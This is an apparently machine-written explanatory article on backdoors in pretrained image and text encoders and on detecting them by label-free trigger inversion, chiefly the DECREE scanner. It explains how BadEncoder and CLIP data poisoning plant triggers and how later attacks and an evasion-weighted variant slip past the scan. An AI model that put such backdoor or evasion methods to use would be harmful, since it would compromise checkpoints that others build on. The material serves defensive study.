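# Label-free trigger inversion for pretrained image and text encoders

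## Encoders, backdoors and trigger inversion

Label-free trigger inversion is a way to check a pretrained encoder for a backdoor. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into an embedding, which is a vector of fixed length. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, which works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Trigger inversion optimises an input pattern until it makes the model misbehave, then uses that pattern to judge whether the model has a backdoor. Researchers developed the technique for classifiers, whose outputs have labels such as "truck" or "stop sign" that the search can target one at a time. An encoder outputs only vectors, so a label-free search needs another goal, usually to find a small pattern that makes the embeddings of unrelated inputs nearly identical.

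### Embeddings and their uses

The individual numbers in an embedding mean little. There are a lot of them: the text encoders in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) produce between 768 and 4,096 per input. What carries the information is which inputs lie close together, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

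$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the embeddings' lengths.

Contrastive training is what ties these angles to content. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, explain it through SimCLR, a popular recipe for unlabelled images. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each, by random cropping, blurring and the like. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

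$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is a vector that a small extra network computes from the embedding, and $\tau$ is a constant, the temperature. The loss falls as the two copies grow more alike and as copy $i$ grows less like everything else in the batch. Nobody has to say what any picture shows. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the Internet, applies the same idea to an image encoder and a text encoder together. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it for the $N(N-1)$ mismatched combinations in the batch, so that a photograph of a dog ends up near the sentence "a photo of a dog" in a shared space.

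Developers can turn an image encoder into a classifier by computing embeddings for a labelled dataset and training a small network, called a downstream classifier, on them. With CLIP, they can skip this training and use zero-shot classification, in which they write one caption per class, embed the captions, and give each image the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. Large vision-language models also use vision encoders to process images.

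Dense retrievers use the same geometry to rank documents in search. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) defines a dense retriever as a system that scores a document $d$ against a query $x$ by $\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(d))$, where $f$ is the query encoder, $g$ is the document encoder, and sim is typically an inner product or a cosine. The system returns the $K$ highest-scoring documents.

Most people who use an encoder download a checkpoint, a released set of model weights, instead of training their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues point out that reusing public checkpoints is common for retrievers too, because training one is expensive. A single doctored checkpoint can therefore end up in many applications through no fault of their builders.

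### What a backdoor in an encoder does

In a classifier, a backdoor sends every triggered input to a class of the attacker's choosing. In an encoder the attacker has to choose a place in the embedding space instead. Jia and colleagues showed how to do this with an attack that they call BadEncoder. The attacker starts from a clean encoder $f$ and fine-tunes a copy of it, $f'$. They pick a trigger $e$, for instance a white square in the bottom right corner, and a target class in some task that a victim might later build. They also collect at least one reference image $r$ of that class, which can come from the Internet, and a stock of unlabelled images $x$. Writing $x\oplus e$ for an image with the trigger stamped on it, the fine-tuning pushes $f'$ towards three conditions:

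- clean inputs keep their embeddings, $f'(x)\approx f(x)$;
- the target keeps its embedding, $f'(r)\approx f(r)$;
- triggered inputs move to the target, $f'(x\oplus e)\approx f'(r)$.

Each of the three conditions has a loss equal to the negative average cosine similarity between its two sides. Gradient descent minimises a weighted sum of these losses.

Jia and colleagues removed the losses one at a time. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a victim's classifier for STL-10, both sets of small photographs in ten classes, with "truck" as the target. With all three losses, 99.73% of triggered test images were classified as trucks, and accuracy on clean images was 76.18%, against 76.14% for a classifier built on the clean encoder. Without the loss that pulls triggered images towards the target, the share classified as trucks fell to 9.48%, roughly chance. Without the loss that keeps the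 target fixed, it was 59.15%. Removing the loss on clean inputs did the most harm. Clean accuracy fell to about 50%, and the share of triggered images classified as trucks fell to 9.09% because the classifier no longer recognised the reference image as a truck.

The attack depends on the downstream classifier recognizing the reference image. When the attackers backdoored three encoders, each with a different truck photograph as the reference, the attack success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier misclassified the last two photographs. The attacker controls where the encoder maps triggered inputs in feature space, but their label depends on a classifier the attacker never touches, which matters a good deal for detection.

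The percentages above are attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect. These rates need to be compared with the rate for a clean encoder. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from Google Street View, a classifier built on a clean encoder already assigned 37.53% of triggered images to the target digit, because that digit is the most common class. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter flip rate alongside the usual rate. The flip rate excludes images that already belong to the target class and counts only predictions that the trigger changes. On a two-class tumour dataset, one older attack scored 57% by the usual definition and under 2% by the flip rate.

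BadEncoder requires control of the weights. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defending encoders, distinguishes this kind of attack, in which the attacker manipulates training and then publishes the model, from data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds bad examples to data that somebody else trains on. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used data poisoning against CLIP-style models, with a caption as the target. They stamped a small patch on assorted images and paired each one with a caption that mentions the target label, such as "basketball". Contrastive training then moves patched images towards basketball captions. Training could satisfy the loss just as well by moving the captions towards the images, but using many different captions makes that solution harder, so the image encoder changes instead.

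Carlini and Terzis poisoned only 300 image-caption pairs in a dataset of three million (0.01%) and reached an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification, using a patch that covered less than 1% of the image. The embeddings of two unrelated images that both carried the patch had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 typically for natural images in the same model. The patched images' embeddings were still far from identical, but the attackers chose only images and captions and did not train for similarity directly. Research on poisoned CLIP data still uses this threat model. For example, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses it with poisoned captions that can follow a template such as "a photo of a" plus the target's name.

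### Trigger inversion with labels

Label-free searches adapt *Neural Cleanse*, a method by Wang, Yao and colleagues that treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. Making a clean classifier label every image "stop sign" takes a large change to each image, but if the model has a backdoor to "stop sign", a change no bigger than the attacker's trigger is enough. The defender can therefore work out the smallest change that moves every image into each class, and look for a class where that change is suspiciously small.

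To find the price for a class $y$, the search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The stamped image is

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and 0 leaves it alone. The search then minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\,F(x')\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean images, where $F$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its error with respect to class $y$, and $\|m\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight $\lambda$ changes as the search goes on, so that the pattern shrinks while still sending more than 99% of the images to $y$. The defender repeats all this for every class and ends up with one pattern size per class.

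An outlier test then compares the pattern sizes across classes. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its size from the median size, divided by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of those distances across all classes. The deviation is first multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. For example, if the median pattern replaces 64 pixels, the scaled deviation is 13, and one class needs only 16 pixels, that class's index is 48/13, or about 3.7. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

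Neural Cleanse scored all six backdoored classifiers above 3 and the matching clean ones below 2. It also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, where a full scan took 5.2 hours. The recovered trigger can differ from the attacker's. In two models whose triggers covered 7% of the image, the search found masks that were several times smaller and in a different place, but they activated the backdoor just as well. Recovering a trigger that works is enough to judge whether the model is backdoored. Jin and colleagues still treated Neural Cleanse as a standard detection baseline in 2026.

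### Scanning an encoder through a classifier

Neural Cleanse needs a target class $y$, which an encoder does not have. The obvious workaround is to train a downstream classifier on the suspect encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-10 and backdoored it with an SVHN image of the digit one as the target. They then trained three classifiers on it, for SVHN, STL-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 categories), and ran two classifier scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on each.

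| Downstream classifier | Neural Cleanse anomaly index (flagged above 2) | ABS score (flagged above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, contains the target | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor through the SVHN classifier but missed it through the other two, although all three classifiers used the same encoder. A defender working with traffic signs would therefore have judged this checkpoint clean.

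The pattern sizes for the ten STL-10 classes did not reveal the backdoor, which is a little surprising. Triggered images still land near the embedding of a house-number digit, and an STL-10 classifier has to assign that region to some class, so one might expect the trigger to create a shortcut into that class. Perhaps the classifier's training images never fall in that region, and its predictions there are unstable enough to prevent the shortcut.

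Neural Cleanse may miss a backdoor even when the defender guesses the right task. The index of 2.18 is barely above the cutoff and comes from one encoder. Jia and colleagues had earlier run Neural Cleanse on classifiers for the tasks their attacks targeted, also using encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. It scored 1.34 for SVHN, 1.94 for GTSRB and 1.25 for STL-10, and so missed all three backdoors. The SVHN row in the table is therefore better read as the best case for this approach than as its normal performance.

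Feng and colleagues note that zero-shot use removes even this option, because there is no trained classifier to scan. A defender could write captions and treat them as classes, but would have to guess the attacker's caption. Guessing is hopeless when the target is an image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), whose attack makes triggered inputs resemble one chosen picture, notes that a defender cannot go through all possible images as they could a list of classes.

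One could also train a detector on examples of clean and backdoored encoders. MNTD, which takes this approach for classifiers, needs 2,048 models of each kind in its full form. According to Feng and colleagues, creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours, so the backdoored half alone would take about eleven years of computing. Jia and colleagues tried a smaller version, with 200 of each, on six encoders, and its average accuracy was 0.52, no better than chance.

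The defender has the encoder's weights, so they can run it on any input and compute the gradients that the optimisation needs. (The defender in *DEFUSE* works with a black box and tries to detect individual triggered inputs instead.) They also have some unlabelled inputs, either a small part of the pretraining data (under 10% in Feng and colleagues' setting) or, if those data are unavailable, clean images from elsewhere, called shadow data. They do not know the trigger, the target or the attacker's intended tasks, and they want to find out whether the checkpoint is backdoored before anyone builds on it. Feng and colleagues designed the scanner DECREE for this situation. It does without classes and searches for a small pattern that brings unrelated images to nearly the same embedding.

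## How DECREE searches an image encoder for a collapsing pattern

Training an encoder to map every triggered image to one target also makes those images' embeddings similar to one another. DECREE exploits this side effect of the attack, which a defender can measure without knowing the target. Feng and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, for a clean encoder and a backdoored one.

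| | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

On the clean encoder, the trigger raises the similarity between images only a little, and some rise is expected because all the images now share a patch. On the backdoored encoder, the same patch makes 1,024 unrelated photographs almost indistinguishable. Without the trigger, the two encoders look much alike, so the defender learns little by measuring clean images. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so they must search for a pattern with the same effect.

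### What counts as collapse

Take $N$ unrelated images and stamp the same pattern on each, giving $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$. With $E$ for the encoder, the average pairwise similarity is

$$C=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)$$

The pattern collapses the encoder on these images if $C$ is above 0.99, the level that Feng and colleagues chose. (Their formula has a minus sign in front of the cosine, so in the paper the threshold appears as −0.99.)

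If we scale every embedding to length 1 and average them, $C$ is the squared length of the average vector. This length is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and small when they point in many directions and largely cancel. At $C=0.99$, the average has length 0.995, which is also the mean cosine between the embeddings and their average. That corresponds to an angle of about six degrees. Because cosine similarity ignores length, collapsed embeddings point in nearly the same direction but may differ in length.

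The double sum includes every image paired with itself, and these $N$ pairs always score 1, which makes the requirement slightly easier to meet. If $s$ is the average over pairs of different images, then

$$C=\frac{1+(N-1)s}{N},\qquad\text{so } C>0.99 \text{ requires } s>0.99-\frac{0.01}{N-1}$$

With DECREE's batch of 128 images, $s$ has to exceed 0.98992 instead of 0.99, a difference too small to matter. With a batch of two, it would only have to exceed 0.98.

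At this level, the average leaves hardly any room for even one image that the pattern fails to move. Suppose that 127 images in a batch collapse perfectly and the last keeps a similarity of 0.22 to the others, about what unrelated images have on a clean encoder. Then $C$ is 0.988 and the pattern fails. This strictness suits the backdoors that Feng and colleagues set out to find, which use one fixed patch and work on images of every class except the target's. If a backdoor worked on only some classes, most batches would contain images it didn't move, and the search would have to enlarge the pattern until it moved those too.

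Collapse alone is not evidence of a backdoor, because every encoder has a collapsing pattern. A pattern that replaces the whole image makes all $N$ stamped images identical, so any encoder gives them the same embedding and $C$ is exactly 1. The useful question is therefore how small a collapsing pattern can be.

### The search

DECREE answers that question with the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ familiar from Neural Cleanse, where a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel. The search solves

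$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(m,\Delta)>0.99$$

It goes as follows.

1. The defender collects unlabelled images, 1,000 of them in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and starts from a random mask and pattern. The mask has one value per pixel, which applies to all three colour channels. The pattern has a separate value for each channel.
2. They draw a batch of 128 images and stamp each one: $x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$.
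3. They run the stamped images through the encoder and compute $C$ from the embeddings.
4. They compute the gradient with respect to $m$ and $\Delta$ and adjust both, so as to bring $C$ above 0.99 and make the mask as small as that constraint allows. The encoder's own weights never change.
5. After many rounds of this they measure the final mask.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot enforce a hard constraint like the one on $C$, but the adjustable weight $\lambda$ from Neural Cleanse works here too. The search minimises $-C+\lambda\|m\|_1$, lowering $\lambda$ when $C$ drops below 0.99 and raising it again when $C$ is above that threshold.

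DECREE runs a single search per encoder because there are no classes to go through. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this search took 15 to 20 seconds on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse and ABS took roughly 2 to 10 minutes on classifiers built from the same encoders, in addition to the more than an hour needed to train each classifier.

The drawback of DECREE's speed is that it produces only one number per encoder, with nothing inside the encoder to compare it with, whereas Neural Cleanse can compare a model's classes with one another. The threshold for a small number must therefore come from experience with other encoders.

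### Images for the search

Ideally, the search images come from the encoder's pretraining data. Feng and colleagues assume that the defender has only a small part of this data, since anyone who had all of it could train a clean encoder and would not need to scan a suspect one. Shadow data can be used instead. When Feng and colleagues scanned encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with images from STL-10, they recovered patterns of similar sizes.

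DECREE's search is based on the argument that the attack links a patch to a place in the embedding space, and that this link should hold whatever image is under the patch. This is sensible for backdoors of this kind because the attacker also wants the trigger to work on images from tasks they have never seen.

The number of images seems to matter little for backdoored encoders. With 50, 100 and 1,000 images, the recovered patterns had L1 norms of 105.2, 106.59 and 113.99. The slight rise makes sense, because one pattern has to work on more images. Using too few images is a risk with clean encoders, which these figures do not cover. Tao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* that with a handful of images, an optimiser easily finds an adversarial perturbation, a change that exploits ordinary quirks of the network rather than a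 backdoor. A clean encoder could then yield a small pattern and be mistaken for a backdoored one. Their rule of thumb, based on experience, is that about 15 images are typically enough to avoid this.

### Which pixels the mask counts

Anyone who implements DECREE from the paper's equations will run into a trap. The formula in step 2 follows the Neural Cleanse convention, but Feng and colleagues define their mask the other way round. Writing $k$ for it, to keep the two apart, the stamped image is

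$$x'=k\cdot x+(1-k)\cdot\Delta$$

so that 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it. A few lines later, however, the paper sets out to minimise the norm of this same mask, which would mean keeping as little of the original image as possible.

As written, that problem has a trivial solution in which $k$ is 0 everywhere. The norm is then 0, its minimum, and the pattern covers the whole image, so $C$ is 1 and the constraint holds. Every encoder would get a score of 0, and DECREE would flag them all.

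The quantity to minimise is the replaced area, $\|1-k\|_1$, which is the $\|m\|_1$ of the search above. The rest of the paper only makes sense if it is read this way. Feng and colleagues look for the smallest trigger that makes embeddings similar, and they treat an encoder as suspect when the recovered trigger takes up a small part of the input. They also give the attacker's real trigger, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, an L1 norm of 300, which is 100 replaced pixels times three colour channels. Counting the unchanged pixels in the same way would give 2,772.

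The released code supports the same conclusion. In its README, Feng and colleagues describe the program's output as the final L1 norm of the inverted triggers, and they list the Neural Cleanse repository among those that inspired their code. They probably took the objective from Neural Cleanse, where minimising the mask's norm is correct, but wrote a new stamping formula with the opposite convention.

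### From pattern size to verdict

The L1 norm grows with the resolution of the image, so DECREE divides it by the largest norm that an input to the encoder can have. Feng and colleagues call the result the proportionate L1 norm, or $\mathcal{PL}^1$:

$$\mathcal{PL}^1=\frac{\text{L1 norm of the recovered trigger}}{\text{maximum L1 norm of an input}}$$

The trigger size is the share of the image that the pattern replaces, with partly replaced pixels counted as fractions. DECREE flags an encoder when this share is below 0.1.

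A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, each at most 1, so the maximum norm is 3,072. For encoders backdoored with the white square, the recovered patterns had an average norm of 113.99, or 0.037 of the maximum, so DECREE flags these encoders. That norm is equivalent to fully replacing 38 of the 1,024 pixels. For another group of encoders, backdoored by an attacker who deliberately kept the triggered embeddings apart during training, the average norm was 430.08, or 0.140 of the maximum, so DECREE does not flag them.

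The mask has 1,024 entries but the denominator is 3,072, so the norm must count each replaced pixel three times, once per channel, as in the figure of 300 for the white square. Tao and colleagues show recovered patterns with norms of 13.55 for a backdoored encoder and 168.82 for a clean one. These norms are presumably counts of pixels, because dividing by 3,072 would give the clean encoder a score of 0.055 and DECREE would flag it. Dividing by 1,024 gives 0.013 and 0.165, which fall on the expected sides of the cutoff.

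A small solid patch and a large faint one can also have the same L1 norm. For example, replacing 38 pixels outright gives the same norm as replacing 380 pixels at a tenth of full strength. $\mathcal{PL}^1$ does not measure how a pattern is distributed over the image, although the patterns that Feng and colleagues recovered from clean encoders tend to spread evenly, whereas those from backdoored encoders cluster towards the corner where the attacker put the square.

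The cutoff of 0.1 rests partly on an assumption about which triggers attackers would use. On a 32 by 32 image it amounts to 102 pixels, just above the area of the white square. Feng and colleagues argue that a trigger covering more than a fifth of an image would be too conspicuous to use, and that triggers up to that size still produce recovered patterns below 0.1. But three clean encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, whose patterns the paper displays, scored only 0.154, 0.118 and 0.191. An optimiser free to choose pixels and colours can therefore make a clean encoder collapse by replacing about 12% to 19% of the image, so the gap that DECREE relies on is much narrower than the whole-image example might suggest.

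### Why the recovered pattern differs from the trigger

DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that works, but the attacker had no reason to choose the smallest one. The effect is clear when the attacker's white square varies in size.

| Attacker's square (pixels) | Its L1 norm | L1 norm of the recovered pattern | $\mathcal{PL}^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 75 | 36.44 | 0.012 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 44.38 | 0.014 |
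| 10 × 10 | 300 | 113.99 | 0.037 |
| 12 × 12 | 432 | 135.19 | 0.044 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 150.76 | 0.049 |

The recovered pattern is always less than half the size of the real trigger, and it grows more slowly than the trigger does. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger during the attack. Wang and colleagues had given a similar explanation for the patterns they recovered from classifiers. In their account, a classifier may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a somewhat different pattern may activate the backdoor more effectively, and the penalty on size then removes unneeded pixels.

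The trigger's colour and texture also affect the recovered norm. It averaged 113.99 for a white 10 by 10 square, 250.43 for a green square of the same size, and 50.09 for one with a random texture. A defender therefore cannot infer the real trigger's size from the size of the recovered one.

The position can differ as well. In one encoder that Tao and colleagues scanned, the recovered pattern resembled the real trigger but was elsewhere in the image. They attributed this to the random changes, such as cropping, that self-supervised training makes to images. Cropping can shift the trigger within the image, so during the attack the encoder is trained on the trigger in many positions and learns to respond to it in more than one.

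On larger encoders, the recovered pattern can be bigger than the real trigger, and nothing above explains why. In three such cases, the trigger had a norm of 1,728. The recovered norm was 7,932 for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of higher-resolution photographs, and 8,060.1 and 8,193.1 for two backdoored CLIP encoders. These norms are between four and five times the trigger's, but the patterns still score only about 0.05 on images of this size.

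The constraint is a likely reason, because the attacker's trigger can be useful without reaching an average similarity of 0.99. On Tao and colleagues' ImageNet encoders, images with the BadEncoder trigger had an average similarity of between 0.87 and 0.93, and the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time. For CLIP the similarity was 0.89. If Feng and colleagues' encoders behaved similarly, the real trigger would have failed DECREE's test for collapse, and the search would have had to add pixels until it found a stronger pattern. The 0.78 that Carlini and Terzis measured for their poisoned model would fail by a wider margin. On the CIFAR-10 encoder at the start of this section, the trigger only just passes, at 0.9904.

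As with classifiers, finding a pattern that works is enough to judge whether the checkpoint is backdoored. Tao and colleagues found that the small pattern recovered from a backdoored encoder had a high attack success rate on downstream classifiers. But the pattern is poor evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like, so a defender who used it to filter incoming images could miss those containing the actual trigger.

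### Collapse, displacement and size

Collapse describes where the stamped images lie relative to one another. Displacement describes how far each one has moved from its own starting point. For a single image it can be written as

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(E(x),E(x')\big)$$

which is 0 when the pattern leaves the embedding's direction unchanged and 1 when the new embedding is at right angles to the old. Trigger size belongs to the input and has nothing to do with the embedding space at all. DECREE demands collapse, minimises size and never computes displacement.

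Stamping a pattern on images can move their embeddings a long way without collapsing them. If the embeddings traded places, so that the stamped dog landed where the clean ship had been and the stamped ship where the clean truck had been, displacement would be large for every image, but the average pairwise similarity would not change.

Collapse does force some displacement if the clean embeddings are well spread out. By the geometric reading of $C$, clean images with an average similarity of $\bar s$ have a mean cosine of at most $\sqrt{\bar s}$ to any single direction, so if they all collapse onto one direction, their average displacement is at least $1-\sqrt{\bar s}$. This minimum is 0.53 for the clean encoder in the first table, where $\bar s=0.2193$, but only 0.15 for a backdoored CLIP encoder that Tao and colleagues tested, where clean images already had an average similarity of 0.72.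 The threshold on $C$ is the same however similar the clean embeddings are, so if their average similarity were above 0.99, an empty mask would satisfy the constraint and DECREE would report a trigger of size zero.

Tao and colleagues also measured how far the triggered images lie, as a group, from the clean images, relative to the spread of the clean ones. Unlike displacement, this measure ignores which point came from which image, so it would be zero in the example of images trading places. Attacks can produce the same collapse at very different distances from the clean images. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, with traffic signs as the victim's task, BadEncoder gave an average similarity of 0.99 at a distance of 12.95. The WB attack, which Tao and colleagues adapted from classifiers and which is designed to keep triggered images statistically close to clean ones, gave 0.97 at a distance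 of 1.98.

These distances bear on Feng and colleagues' explanation of why small patterns suffice. Feng and colleagues infer from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings that a backdoored encoder gathers triggered images in a dense area close to the clusters of clean images and surrounded by them, so a small change to an image is enough to push it in. But Tao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DECREE, describe BadEncoder's triggered images as lying far outside the clean ones, at more than 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean images.

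The prediction that backdoored encoders need smaller patterns applies however far away the dense area is, because the attacker trained the encoder to move an image's embedding to the target whenever a small patch appears. $\mathcal{PL}^1$ counts pixels, and DECREE flagged both BadEncoder's and the WB attack's encoders despite the difference in distance. However, the prediction assumes that triggered images end up in the same place. Tao and colleagues designed their attack, DRUPE, to scatter them across the region of the target class. In the same setting, it reduced their average similarity to 0.34, while 97.22% of them still received the attacker's label.

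## How reliably DECREE flags backdoored image encoders

In its original evaluation, DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones. Nearly all of those backdoors worked at least 99% of the time, and all of them used a fixed patch as the trigger. Researchers have since built backdoors that work almost as well but evade DECREE. Even at the original error rates, most flags would be false alarms if backdoored checkpoints are rare.

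### The 2023 evaluation

Few backdoored encoders were publicly available, so Feng and colleagues made their own. They used BadEncoder, with a picture as the target, to attack CLIP's image encoder and encoders trained only on images. They also attacked CLIP's image encoder with Carlini and Terzis's poisoning method, which uses captions as the target. Each attack had three versions, aimed at a "priority" traffic sign, the house-number digit one and a truck. DECREE used thresholds of 0.99 for similarity and 0.1 for $\mathcal{PL}^1$ throughout.

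| Target | Pretraining data | Architecture | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 2 of 30 | 90 of 90 |
| Image | CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 0 of 30 | 90 of 90 |
| Image | CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0 of 15 | 45 of 45 |
| Image | ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Image | CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet50 | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
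| Caption | CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet50 | 0 of 12 | 33 of 36 |

All three misses came from the caption attack on the digit one, where DECREE flagged 9 of 12 encoders. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to caption attacks having many targets, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of a one", which makes triggered images cluster less tightly than they do around a single picture. That can't fully explain the misses, because the attacks on "priority" and "truck" used the same caption templates and DECREE flagged all 24 of those encoders. Chance may also have contributed, since 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

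These misses were due more to the cutoff than to the scores. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a cutoff, is here the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder has a smaller $\mathcal{PL}^1$ than a randomly chosen clean one. It was 0.998 across all 444 encoders and 1.000 for the CLIP encoders alone, so even the three missed encoders scored below every clean CLIP encoder. Feng and colleagues note that a slightly higher cutoff would have caught them.

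A cutoff that suits CLIP may not suit other encoders. In the paper, one clean CLIP encoder scores 0.167 and one clean ImageNet encoder scores 0.111. Raising the cutoff to 0.12 would wrongly flag the ImageNet encoder but not the CLIP one. A defender could set a separate cutoff for each kind of encoder, but would need several clean encoders of that kind to choose it.

DECREE did about as well with shadow data. When it used STL-10 images to search for triggers in CIFAR-10 encoders, its scores still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. Feng and colleagues also count the CLIP rows of the table as shadow-data tests, since CLIP's pretraining data are not public. But they fine-tuned the CLIP encoders on ImageNet, which is public, so those rows are a slightly easier test than the shadow-data label suggests.

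The scanner also worked on patches of different sizes, positions and colours. Scores averaged below 0.05 for white squares of every size tested, and moving the square to the centre or the upper left hardly changed the score. Colour made more difference, with averages of 0.081 for purple squares and 0.082 for green. Each figure is a mean over five encoders, so one or two encoders with a coloured trigger could have scored above 0.1 even though the average was lower.

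### How the test encoders were chosen

For the attacks with an image target, Feng and colleagues scanned an encoder only if a downstream classifier built on it had an attack success rate of at least 99% and an accuracy above 70%. The 99.1% detection rate was therefore measured on backdoors that almost never fail. An attacker may accept a much lower success rate, and a weaker backdoor probably gives triggered images less similar embeddings, which makes it harder for DECREE to find.

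For the caption attack, the evaluation kept only encoders with a z-score above 2.5. Carlini and Terzis devised this score to measure how much more similar the embeddings of patched images are than those of ordinary images, relative to the usual spread. Selecting on it favours encoders that place triggered images close together, which is the pattern DECREE looks for. DECREE's results on these encoders were still the worst in the evaluation.

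The triggers also varied little in the main evaluation. Each was a white square in the bottom right corner, 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 images and 24 pixels wide on larger ones. Feng and colleagues state that they consider only static triggers, which are the same on every image, and give patches as their example.

The tested encoders are less varied than their number suggests. CIFAR-10 encoders make up 225 of the 333 backdoored ones. All 444 encoders are ResNets, an older family of image networks, whereas many encoders that people download today are transformers. The two CLIP rows may even share their clean encoders, because the clean patterns shown for them in the paper have exactly the same norm, 25,205.1. If so, there were 99 distinct clean encoders, not 111. The two false alarms would then give a rate of 2.0% instead of 1.8%, a small change, but the evidence on large encoders would come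 from only 24 clean models. None of those 24 was flagged, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

### Weak backdoors and whole-image triggers

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE on three newer attacks. It flagged CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, at a $\mathcal{PL}^1$ of about 0.08. It missed SSLBackdoor and CTRL, which both scored about 0.23, well inside the range of clean encoders.

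SSLBackdoor's attack success rate was below 10% in the DECREE test. With ten classes, that is no better than chance, so DECREE's miss did little harm. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that SSLBackdoor reached between 33% and 53% on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, when the patch appeared in random positions, but only about 11% when it stayed in one corner. Scanning encoders backdoored with randomly placed patches would be a better test of DECREE.

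DECREE's failure to detect CTRL is more serious. CTRL's trigger is spread over the whole image, which puts it outside DECREE's scope, but its attack success rate in the same comparison was between 62% and 85%. A defender who scanned such an encoder would get a reassuring score even though the backdoor was usable.

Later attacks have shown that Feng and colleagues were wrong to conclude in 2023 that triggers without an obvious feature such as a patch can hardly succeed against encoders. Feng and colleagues had adapted two whole-image triggers, WaNet and Invisible, from attacks on classifiers. On encoders these reached an attack success rate of only about 10%, compared with 99.73% for BadEncoder's patch. Those results made it reasonable at the time to consider whole-image triggers a minor gap, although CTRL was already an exception.

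### The cost of evading the scan

A published scanner also has to withstand attackers who know how it works. Feng and colleagues tested this by modifying their own attack to evade DECREE. They varied how much weight the attack gave to evasion and trained ten encoders at each setting. All were ResNet18 models pretrained on CIFAR-10, with an STL-10 truck as the target.

| Weight on evasion | Average $\mathcal{PL}^1$ | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
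|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.73% | 76.22% |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.60% | 72.95% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.90% | 72.48% |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.00% | 72.08% |

The attacker can get past the cutoff, but as the average score rises from 0.056 to 0.140, the attack success rate falls from 99.7% to 69.9% and clean accuracy drops by almost four points. Feng and colleagues infer that it is difficult to evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate.

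The table is less reassuring than that, because a backdoor that works seven times out of ten is still dangerous. An attacker also doesn't need to reach 0.140, since anything above 0.1 passes the scan. The table has no setting between 0.084 and 0.140, but linear interpolation between those two rows gives a success rate of about 87% at the cutoff. The experiment also tests only one way of evading the scan, so it cannot rule out another that reduces the success rate less.

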